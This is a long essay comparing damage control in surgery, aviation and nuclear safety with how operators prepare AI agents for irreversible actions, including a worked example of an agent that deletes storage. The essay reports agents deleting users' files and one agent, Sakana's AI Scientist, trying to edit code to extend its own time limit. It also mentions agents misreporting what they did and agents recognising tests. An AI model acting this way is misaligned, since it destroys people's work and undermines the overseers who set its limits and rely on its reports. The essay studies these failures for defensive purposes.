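A patient with several gunshot wounds in the abdomen can die during a technically perfect repair. Heavy bleeding makes the body cold and the blood acidic, which impairs clotting, so the patient bleeds more. A long operation makes all of this worse.

In 1993 Michael Rotondo, William Schwab and colleagues in Philadelphia described a way to break the cycle. They called it damage control, after the navy's term for keeping a damaged ship afloat. The surgeon stops the bleeding, closes torn bowel to stop leaks, packs the abdomen with pads and covers it temporarily. Intensive care staff then warm the patient and restore clotting, and the surgeon does the full repairs a day or two later.

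Rotondo and colleagues compared 24 patients treated with damage control with 22 whose surgeons had tried to complete every repair in one operation. Survival was nearly the same, at 58% and 55%. But among the patients with the worst injuries, 10 of 13 survived after damage control and 1 of 9 after the full operation. The groups were small, the data came from old records, and surgeons had chosen the treatment for each patient. Twenty years later, a Cochrane review still found no randomised trial.

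Damage control can cause infections and hernias and requires at least one more operation, so it needlessly harms patients who could have tolerated a full repair. Surgeons at one trauma centre in Houston reviewed their own decisions and cut its use from 39% of emergency abdominal operations to 23%, with no rise in deaths. The method still makes sense for the worst cases, but they are hard to recognise early. Surgeons use the patient's temperature, blood acidity and blood loss as warning signs, because it is too late to switch once a full repair is obviously failing.

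### The lander as a lifeboat

The crew of Apollo 13 survived the explosion in their main spacecraft because they had a second one attached. Engineers had built the lander to keep two men alive for about two days, and it kept three alive for about three and a half days. The crew switched off almost everything and drank very little, since the lander also needed water to cool its electronics. The lander didn't carry enough filters to remove the carbon dioxide that three men breathed out. The main spacecraft had enough, but its filters were square and the lander's sockets were round. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard and tape, and controllers read the instructions to the crew over the radio.

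Much of the response to the Apollo 13 failure already existed before the flight, although the mission is famous for improvisation. In 1969 the Apollo 9 crew had fired a lander's engine to push the two joined craft. In a simulation for Apollo 10, the trainers made the main craft's fuel cells fail, and the controllers couldn't power up the lander in time to save the simulated crew. Some of those controllers kept working on how to use the lander as a lifeboat, although many colleagues thought such a failure too unlikely to bother with.

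The explosion happened at a lucky time, on the way out, when the lander was still attached and its tanks were full. After a landing, the crew would have discarded the lander before heading home. They had two independent sets of engines, oxygen and power for only part of the flight, and only because the mission needed a lander.

### A checklist for the wrong altitude

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

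The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, had started the checklist for losing both engines. Airbus had written it for a failure at high altitude, where a crew has many minutes to restart the engines while the aircraft glides. The crew got through about a third of its three pages and never reached the items for landing on water. At the start, Sullenberger had switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. The National Transportation Safety Board credited this with keeping the electrical supply steady, which let the flight computers keep protecting the aircraft from a stall.

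The Board also had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator. Some who turned back as soon as the birds struck reached a runway. In one run the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, and did not reach one. The Board recommended a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

Airbus's list worked only if the plane had enough height, and the procedure in the Halden simulator worked only if the radiation monitors did. Both were otherwise sound, but their writers had not planned for the loss of these conditions. People who write emergency responses can look for such conditions by asking what the crew must still have for the response to work.

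### Training the team

Sullenberger and Skiles had first flown together three days before the accident. They could divide the work in seconds because airlines train pilots in standard roles. Airlines began this training, called crew resource management, around 1980, after accidents in which a junior pilot had seen the problem and the captain had not acted on it. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of the training and found that crews liked it and generally behaved differently afterward, but the studies could not establish whether it prevented accidents.

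Surgery offers a better test, because enough patients die after operations for researchers to count them. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Julia Neily and colleagues studied hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Each hospital prepared for two months and then trained its surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses together for a day. The staff learnt to challenge one another about safety, and to use checklists to guide briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. They then had quarterly coaching by telephone for a year.

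The study covered 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals between 2006 and 2008. The figures below are deaths per 1,000 operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

| Hospitals | At the start | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 that trained | 17 | 14 | 18% fall |
| 34 that had not yet trained | 15 | 14 | 7% fall, possibly chance |

The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the untrained ones, and both groups ended at the same rate. Unusually bad results tend to move back towards the average on their own, so training may not explain the whole difference of two deaths per 1,000. When Neily and colleagues matched trained hospitals with similar untrained ones, deaths still fell about 50% more in the trained group. They also found that deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 for every three months a hospital had spent in the programme, which a drift towards the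 average would not easily produce.

The department did not train hospitals in random order, so those that were already improving may have gone first. The programme also included checklists, and the study can't separate their effect from that of teamwork. The study is still stronger evidence than there is for aviation, and it fits the Norwegian finding that surgical checklists reduced infections by more than the extra antibiotics and blankets could explain.

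### Reports of accidents that nearly happened

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

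In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

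Near misses are useful partly because they are much more common than accidents. Suppose an airline makes 20,000 flights a year, a certain misunderstanding occurs once in 1,000 flights, and one misunderstanding in 100 ends in a crash. The airline can expect 20 misunderstandings a year but only one crash every five years, and in 82% of years it will have no crash to learn from. If clearer wording halves the misunderstandings, staff will probably see the difference within two years, but they would need many decades to see it in the number of crashes.

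This calculation assumes that people report every case. Reporting is voluntary, so reports may rise because an event has become more common or only because more people have heard of the scheme. The calculation also assumes that near misses and crashes have the same causes. If the new wording prevents only misunderstandings that pilots would have caught anyway, the number of reports will fall without any drop in crashes.

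At Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry learnt the danger of not sharing such events. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The crew had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. In early 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that another crew might do the same in worse conditions. His warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when the accident happened there in March 1979.

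Later that year the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which analyses events at every plant, circulates the lessons and sends teams with staff from other plants to inspect. A world association followed in 1989, after Chernobyl. But sharing lessons doesn't ensure that plants act on them. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold the pressure. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion for years, and the plant's managers had seen signs of it.

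### What one case can teach

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways an organisation can learn more from a short history. It can study each event in more detail, looking at every decision and its immediate effects as well as the final outcome, and asking people with different interests to interpret it. It can also treat near misses and plausible imagined events as part of its experience. The investigators of Flight 1549 did both. They drew lessons about checklist length and the value of 35 seconds from a flight on which nobody died, and they used simulator runs to find out what would have happened if the pilots had chosen differently.

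March and his colleagues judge learning by whether it is reliable, meaning that people come to share an understanding of what happened, and valid, meaning that this understanding helps them predict and control what happens next. An organisation's learning can be reliable without being valid. American Airlines, for example, taught its pilots a clear and widely shared but wrong lesson about turbulence behind large aircraft.

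Near misses are especially easy to misread because they can be taken as signs of either safety or danger, and people tend to choose the comfortable reading. The nuclear near misses that Sagan collected can be read both ways. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as the manager of a plain success. NASA's managers had read the damaged O-rings in a similar way before *Challenger*.

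Detail about one accident also can't replace a larger sample. Thirty observations of it all concern the same crew on the same day, so they don't show how common the observed problems are. One case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen and suggest what to look for elsewhere. To find out how often a problem occurs, researchers have to study flights that went well too, as Degani and Wiener did with checklists.

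### Taking back what an agent did

Operators of AI agents can prepare for failure in ways that surgeons can't, because software can copy much of what an agent works on. They can keep backups, which are separate copies of data, and checkpoints, which are saved states of a whole task that the software can return to. If neither can restore what was lost, the operator may still be able to compensate for it, for example with a refund.

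The operator can work out the limit of each of these beforehand. With nightly backups, a deletion loses up to a day's work, and half a day's on average. If the operator keeps each backup for seven days, the backups don't help with a mistake that nobody notices until the eighth day.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 as a way to plan compensation in databases. In a saga, the designer breaks a long transaction into short steps and pairs each with another step that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system offsets the third, then the second, then the first. SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, applies the idea to groups of agents. According to Kang and colleagues, it creates the compensating actions when it plans the work, checkpoints the workflow, and runs the compensations in reverse order after a failure. The language model generates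 this recovery logic, so the logic may contain mistakes that nobody finds until a failure.

STRATUS, a system for agents that repair faults in cloud services, takes a checkpoint before each limited group of actions and scores the fault's severity afterwards. If the actions have made things worse, a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try again. This is possible only for actions that have a working undo. STRATUS's developers reported that it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two standard sets of tests.

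Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach, with a register of compensating actions, on the simulated customer service jobs they used for POLAR. It raised the average reward in 7 of 18 combinations of model and business, and the two strongest models did worse with it in all three businesses. The test used only an adaptation of one part of SagaLLM, so it doesn't establish how well the full system works. But it suggests that a recovery mechanism can hinder an agent that would have done the job correctly without it.

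Restoring a checkpoint can also create a new error. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. It no longer has a record of the payment, so it may pay again. Payment services can ignore a repeated request if it carries the same reference number, but the restarted agent may generate a new number. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that addresses this by recording irreversible effects and restricting what a restored agent may repeat.

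### An undo that erased a colleague's work

In experiments reported in November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tested whether undoing an agent's action restores what people want back. In one set, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases a colleague then edited it too. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four versions.

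| What the colleague changed | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Undo stops, both edits stay | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| The same line | Colleague's work erased | Undo stops, both edits stay | Undo stops, both edits stay |

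The restore worked as intended and returned the file to its earlier state byte for byte, but that state didn't include the colleague's work, so the work was lost. The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent started, but it also destroyed the row.

The usual undo command in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, had a subtler fault. After an agent saved a version, the command restored everything the researchers measured, as long as nothing else was going on. If the agent had saved in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. A programmer who then saved again would get an ordinary version with no link to the second line of work. If a colleague had saved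 a later version, going back one step removed the colleague's version from the end of the branch and left the agent's in place.

The researchers' registry had classed saving a version in Git as restorable, but the experiment showed that this label needed a condition. Where a colleague had made later changes, the researchers prevented the loss by checking, just before the undo, that the item was still as the agent had left it. For example, the software changes a price back from 12 to 10 only if it is still 12. If somebody has since made it 15, the undo does nothing and a person decides. This check would not help in the middle of a merge, because the agent's version is still unchanged and the undo still loses the markers.

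Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, using small files and databases made for the purpose, so the results don't show how often real systems fail. Their tests also made changes one after another, and an undo that runs while someone else is typing could go wrong in other ways. But software like this behaves the same way each time, so one case is enough to show that an undo command works only under certain conditions.

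### The lost television season

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared from the production company's server. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that the company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

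TV4's account changed during the day, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that an AI agent had not acted on its own and that the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. By mid-afternoon TV4 was attributing the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not to AI.

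These statements may conflict less than they seem to. If someone gave an agent permission to delete files it had no need to touch, that was a human error too. But TV4 has not published its investigation, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out that nobody has reported what the agent's job on the server was. The public evidence does not establish whether an agent deleted anything.

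The cause of the loss matters less for containment than for blame, since a working backup would have saved the season from a careless editor, a broken disk or an agent. The raw footage did survive, which is why hundreds of people can edit the show again. Companies often discover that a backup has failed only when they need it, because a broken backup causes no trouble until then. They can check a backup by regularly restoring some of its files to a separate place and opening them. If a backup fails at a random time and nobody tests it for a year, it will have been useless for six months on average before anyone finds out. With monthly tests, that falls to two weeks.

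### Whether agents have an accident record yet

The television case would be hard to enter in any register of accidents, because the cause is in dispute and the evidence is private. Most public records of AI failures have this problem. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and a similar monitor at the OECD rely largely on news reports. They therefore contain the failures that journalists heard about, mostly as described by the injured party or the company responsible, and few near misses. They also don't record how many tasks agents completed safely, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

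Developers have better evidence in their logs, and some have begun to publish it. The Insider mentions a report by Anthropic on unintended actions by its model Claude in other organisations' systems. These actions included a false tip to the police in a murder case and 20 incomplete, false visa applications on a US government website. Such reports can describe exactly what an agent did, but the company chooses which cases to include. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but the law covers only the most serious kinds, and a customer's deleted database would probably not count.

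Operators can learn from these sources about particular dangers, such as powerful passwords left where an agent can read them. But the sources are not yet a usable record like aviation's, in which an independent body collects reports of small errors, protects the people who send them and passes on the lessons. Operators already have the material for one, because every call that an approval gate stops and a reviewer rejects is a near miss with a complete log. They have little reason to share these logs, since a report could embarrass them or reveal a weakness to attackers, and no agency protects them as NASA protects pilots who report errors.

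Air accident investigators cannot repeat a flight with the same tired crew, but a developer can rerun an agent's mistake. If the operator has saved the agent's instructions and everything it had read up to that moment, the developer can rerun the moment 1,000 times in a sealed copy. An agent that makes the same mistake in 600 of the reruns probably has misleading instructions or tools, which someone can correct. One that makes it in 3 of them is mostly sound in that situation, and the operator needs a gate for the rare failure. The reruns cover only one situation, though, and they are possible only while the developer keeps the old model running.

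## Preparing an AI agent for irreversible work: a worked example

Suppose an online software company wants an AI agent to clear unused storage and close the accounts of customers who have left. The agent reads usage records, traces which systems use each storage volume, looks for unpaid bills, and then deletes the volume or closes the account. It makes 10,000 tool calls a month. All figures in this example are illustrative, and a real company would need to use its own.

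Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' calls in general are irreversible. At that rate, 80 of this agent's calls a month need an approval gate. If the agent gets 1% of those wrong, it makes 0.8 errors a month, or nearly ten a year. A reviewer who misses one error in ten lets about one a year through.

The 0.8% is probably too low here, because deleting things is this agent's job. At 5%, the gate would hold 500 calls a month, and the agent would make 60 irreversible errors a year, of which the same reviewer would miss six. These counts also ignore how much each call deletes, which could be a forgotten test file or a customer's whole account.

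The closest precedent is an April 2022 outage at Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work. The outage did not involve AI. Engineers set out to delete an outdated add-on from customers' sites but instead deleted 883 whole sites in 23 minutes, cutting off 775 customers. Restoring the sites took up to 14 days. According to Atlassian's own report (2022), the mistake got past a peer review, a test and a trial batch.

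### Choosing what the agent can touch

The company begins by listing every call that the agent's credentials allow, including those it is not supposed to make, and decides whether to keep, replace or withhold each one. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, proposes three criteria for how closely to monitor an agent. They also help with this choice. The criteria are stakes, or how serious a failure could be; reversibility, or how easily someone can correct it; and affordances, or what the agent's design lets it do, such as combining tools freely or keeping a memory between sessions.

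Closing accounts involves customers' personal data, so the stakes are high, and the company can't do much about that. But it can limit the agent to a few fixed tools and make most deletions reversible. Partnership on AI lists acting through another company's interface as reversible, on certain conditions. PocketOS's agent acted through such an interface, so the company in this example should ask its storage provider what happens to the backups before relying on that label.

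Atlassian's deletion tool accepted the identifier of either an add-on or a site, and deleted whichever it received. The agent's tool should delete only storage volumes and refuse any other identifier. Expiry dates also belong on the list. According to Google Cloud, its staff left one setting blank when they set up a customer's private cloud in early 2023, so the software gave the cloud a one-year term and deleted it when the term ended.

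The most useful change is to replace deletion with a hold, during which the data is out of use but anyone responsible can restore it. After its outage, Atlassian promised to do this across all its systems. By November 2022 it had also reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing to delay the deletion of sites.

With a 30-day hold, a wrong deletion becomes permanent only if nobody notices in time. If owners notice nine in ten, the company permanently loses something about once in ten years instead of once a year. Owners will probably notice fewer, because the agent picks storage that nobody has used lately, so nobody is likely to miss it soon. If an accountant opens the tax records only in April, a 30-day hold that starts in June won't protect them. A 13-month hold would, and the company can move the data to cheaper storage in the meantime. The agent must not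 have permission to shorten the hold.

### Practising on a copy

Atlassian's engineers tested their script in a staging environment, but the test could not have caught the mistake because the wrong identifiers did not exist there. The company's sealed copy therefore needs the real list of accounts and volumes and the links between them, but the files can be empty.

The company then chooses which traps to plant. These might include a live volume with "test" in its name, a closed account that is still in a legal dispute, and a folder that points somewhere else. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who had a coding agent run 11 repair jobs on copies of some working files. Ten went well, but in the other, the test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the live files. The agent followed the links while clearing out the copy and deleted about 48,000 live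 files in under two minutes. The story comes from a since-deleted Reddit post, so it is hard to check.

If the agent handles 300 different traps correctly, its error rate on such cases is probably below 1%, by the rule of three.

### Reviewing the calls that remain

The estimate of one error a year assumes that the reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the agent's. Swain and Guttmann's formulas give the result when they do:

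| Dependence between agent and reviewer | Share of the agent's errors the reviewer misses | Errors that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1.0 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.4 |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.2 |
| High | 55% | 5.3 |
| Complete | 100% | 9.6 |

If dependence is high, a more skilful reviewer would hardly help, so the company would do better to change what the reviewer sees. Someone who reads only the agent's request and its explanation, such as "unused for 180 days", has no information that the agent lacked. Atlassian's peer reviewers checked which function the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. The gate can show the reviewer the volume's owner, last use and links from the storage system, and reveal the agent's reason only after the reviewer has decided.

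In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how people oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. In this example, 1 request in 100 is wrong, and Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of tools that were equally rare. At that miss rate, about three errors a year would get through.

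The company can measure its reviewer by adding five wrong requests a month to the 80 real ones. It should base them on mistakes the agent made in practice, and have the software block them even if the reviewer approves them. A reviewer who misses 10% of them will miss about six in a year, while one who misses 55% will probably miss two or three in the first month. The extra requests also make errors more common, which gives the reviewer more reason to look for them.

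A second copy of the model is an easy reviewer to add, but it should not be able to delete anything. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how an agent wrote a script for clearing temporary files and started a copy of itself to look for flaws. Safety software then switched the work to an older model. That model's test correctly flagged the home directory as dangerous to delete, but the clean-up after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. The developer recovered most of his data. The switch would also have made any earlier testing less relevant, because a different model was now doing the work.

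### Small batches and tested restores

Atlassian's first live batch of 30 sites ran without errors because its engineers had collected the identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding arose. The company should therefore draw its trial batch at random from the list it is about to use.

The company also has to choose how fast the agent may delete. At Atlassian, a customer complained eight minutes after the script started, but staff took another 67 minutes to connect the complaint with the script, which had finished by then. With a limit of ten deletions an hour, Atlassian would have lost 12 or 13 sites instead of 883. The limit would not slow this company's work, because its agent makes only about 80 irreversible calls a month. But the limit has to be set where the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh cite Sakana AI's AI Scientist, an agent built to do scientific research, which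 tried to edit the code to extend its time limit when its experiments ran over.

Atlassian's backups worked, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. Recovery was slow because staff knew how to restore one site but had never built a way to restore hundreds at once, and their first approach involved about 70 steps. They had also deleted some customers' contact details along with the sites, so those customers couldn't report the problem in the usual way. The company should rehearse restoring the largest batch its limits allow, and keep the owners' contact details separately from the sites.

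Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard procedure. An alarm that compared the number of deletions with the number staff expected would have gone off. Madhulika Srikumar, lead author of the Partnership on AI report, argues more generally in Tech Policy Press that restrictions work only against failures somebody predicted, and that monitoring is for the others.

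Sometimes the agent itself reports the mistake. The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent told William Baude, of the University of Chicago, that it had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox.

### What it costs, and when not to deploy

The company also needs to decide in advance when it has finished each stage, and what would tell it that the stage is failing.

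| Stage | Finished when | Sign of failure | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the agent can touch | Someone has classified every call its credentials allow | The log contains a call that is not on the list | 40 hours |
| Practising | The agent handles 300 different traps without an error | It asks for help much less often in service than in tests | 80 hours, then 5 a month for retests |
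| Reviewing | The reviewer catches nine in ten planted errors | Approvals take seconds | 14 hours a month |
| Small batches | 300 live irreversible calls without an error, which takes nearly four months | Staff raise a limit before the agent has earned it | 30 hours |
| Restoring | Staff can restore the largest permitted batch in a day | Customers notice a loss before the alarm does | 20 hours, then 6 a month |

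The preparation takes 170 hours and the upkeep 25 hours a month. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent. If staff now spend 50 hours a month on the work, upkeep would take half that time, and the 25 hours saved each month would make up for the preparation in about seven months.

After that it saves 300 hours a year. With an independent reviewer and no hold, the company saves time overall only if an error that gets through takes less than about 300 hours to fix. With high dependence, the limit is 57 hours. If 500 calls a month are irreversible, reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 83 hours a month, which is more than the work originally took. Reviewing one call in ten would save most of that time but let through about 55 of the 60 errors a year.

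A simpler arrangement is for the agent to propose deletions and a person to carry them out. Most of the agent's value lies in the 9,920 calls a month that find and check things. A person who has spent ten minutes examining a proposed deletion needs only a few more seconds to carry it out, so at this volume the company gains almost nothing by giving the agent permission to delete. Without that permission, the agent can't bypass the gate, as long as nobody leaves a powerful token where it can find one. The case for granting it becomes strong only when there are too many deletions for people to examine, which is also when the review stops working.

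Even proposals are a bad idea if the reviewer can check them only by asking the agent. The company should not let an agent delete data if one error would be intolerable and no hold is possible, as with the only copy of a hospital's records. It should also wait until somebody has time to answer alarms and restore data. A fixed rule, such as deleting temporary files after 90 days, may handle much of the deletion without a language model. But Atlassian's script was ordinary software too, so a rule still needs a hold, a limit and a tested way to restore data.

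### How an agent differs from a member of staff

The plan borrows from professions in which people do the work, so it matters how far agents fail in the same ways. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, take twelve common causes of human error, a list that aircraft maintenance trainers call the "dirty dozen", and propose a counterpart in AI agents for each. Five of them matter most for this job, and the examples are invented:

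| Cause in people | Counterpart in an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | It has more text to process than it can handle, so early instructions lose their effect | After hundreds of calls, it stops following the rule about disputed accounts |
| Pressure | It favours finishing over accuracy | It reports checking five volumes after checking two |
| Complacency | It relies on its training over new information | It treats a volume called "test" as disposable despite a list of live users |
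| Lack of knowledge | It has missing or outdated information | It does not know that the "archive" tool deletes the original |
| Norms | Habits from training conflict with the company's policy | It tidies away files that nobody mentioned |

Bellay and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with human error. The person approach blames or retrains the individual, and the equivalent for agents is retraining the model. The system approach changes the surroundings so that errors are less likely or do less harm, and Bellay and colleagues think agent developers have neglected it. They suggest giving data-heavy subtasks to separate agents so that none has too much text to handle, having the agent work out the consequences of its whole plan before acting, and designing tools that reject unreasonable requests.

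The paper is short and presents ideas without experiments, and some of its parallels are loose. For example, a tired person needs sleep, while an agent with too much text needs only a new session. The paper is more useful as a list of things to test for than as evidence that agents fail in the same ways people do.

Agents also differ from people in ways the list leaves out, most obviously in speed. A nurse who disagrees with a surgeon usually has a few seconds to speak up, but PocketOS's agent erased a company's data within nine seconds. Limiting how fast an agent can delete data gives people time to object.

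Copies of an agent also make the same mistakes. Suppose a company has 100 clerks, and each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new rule about closing accounts. On average one clerk gets it wrong, and the others may notice. If 100 copies of an agent do the work instead, there is a 1% chance that all of them get it wrong on the same day. The average is the same, but the worst case is far worse, and no colleague is likely to notice. Training can also lead people to make the same mistake, as the lesson about turbulence did at American Airlines, though pilots still differ more than copies do.

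A surgeon who has injured a bile duct will probably never forget it, but an agent corrected on Monday may start Tuesday's session unchanged, because a conversation does not change the model. Staff can add the correction to the agent's instructions, but the agent may overlook it among everything else it has to read. Changing the tool or the permission is more reliable because it works whether or not the agent follows the correction.

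An agent also bears no personal risk, whereas pilots are on the aircraft they fly and surgeons can lose their licences. Personal risk does not always prevent mistakes, though, since the surgeons Way studied had every reason to be careful and still cut the wrong duct. Fear also makes people hide mistakes, which is why American pilots who report them get some protection from punishment. An agent has no licence to protect, but it can still misreport what it did, as some did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

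On the other hand, a developer can test an agent far more often than anyone can test a person, and can also log every call and stop the agent at once. These advantages depend on how people use them. Tests mislead if the agent recognises them. Reading a month's log of 10,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, so somebody has to choose which calls to read. Stopping the agent helps only if the alarm goes off before the damage is complete, and a task stopped halfway may leave an account closed but still being billed.

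### Whether these companies can become highly reliable

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, argued in *The Atlantic* that AI developers need to "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his argument and OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI usually releases a system, watches for problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the time for trial and error is over, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

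His position is close to La Porte and Consolini's description of air traffic control and is open to Wildavsky's objection. Developers who aren't allowed to learn from errors after release would have to learn from them in tests, despite the limits of testing.

Some researchers are hopeful that the habits will transfer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Roberts's research as evidence that an organisation can sometimes stay safe with unreliable equipment if its staff actively manage the equipment's known weaknesses. It recommends giving people the authority to refuse to proceed and involving critics who focus on the worst case. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same tradition, including its preoccupation with failure, to agent engineering. Both papers build on studies that, as Roberts acknowledged, had no comparison group.

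In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with the organisations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that the same structural pressures are at work, and that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Their method has the opposite flaw to the Berkeley group's, because they chose only disasters and so can't show how many organisations were under the same pressures and had none. But people have followed many safety procedures without making anyone safer, as the recordings of surgical checklists suggest, and a company that copies airline procedures without the conditions airlines work under may gain little beyond paperwork.

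The conditions differ between a company that develops models and one that uses them. Neither has the near-complete knowledge of its technology that the Berkeley group found in the organizations it studied. The storage company can at least know its accounts and volumes that well, and it can create slack with a 13-month hold and a limit of ten deletions an hour. It has less control than a developer over the model, which its supplier may change.

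The storage company also lacks a pressure that Rochlin thought important. An unsafe reactor loses its licence, but nobody licenses a company to run a storage agent. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a model for AI developers. But American utilities had unusual reasons to cooperate. Most served their own regions and, unlike AI developers, did not compete for customers, and an accident at one plant could have led regulators to close others.

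Atlassian's case can support either side of the argument. The company gave up some speed and convenience for safety, as a highly reliable organisation would, but only after it had cut off 775 customers. Aviation also learned through accidents, as Hassan Shahidi, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, acknowledges in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. He urges AI companies not to wait for a catastrophe. The storage company will face a smaller version of the choice between speed and safety when its backlog grows and somebody proposes raising the limit to 100 an hour.

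### Whether staff can still take over

The plan assumes that people can step in when the agent fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation undermines this assumption. Automation does the easy work, so people lose practice, and then it leaves them the hardest cases.

Some evidence supports her. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, if a little rustily, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. In 2025 researchers in Poland studied experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they began using it. The study was not randomised,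 and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

The opposite argument is that people often lose skills and seldom need them back. Few drivers could start a car with a hand crank, for example. Where stopping is safe, nobody has to take over quickly, and Casner's pilots had kept the handling skills they would need most urgently. If the storage agent breaks, the company can leave the storage uncleared for a week and pay slightly more for it.

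That reply covers the clearing but not the review or the restoring, which have to work on the day something goes wrong. A reviewer who used to do the job knows that the accounts team labels its live volumes oddly. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about a third of the reviewers with that experience will remain after five years, and their replacements will have learned the job from the agent's requests. The reviewers will then depend more on the agent, even though nobody has changed the procedure.

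To prevent this, staff can do one case in ten from beginning to end without seeing the agent's answer. That keeps up their skill and gives the company 96 comparisons a year between their decisions and the agent's. At the old pace, these eight cases a month take five hours, which reduces the time saved from 25 hours a month to 20.
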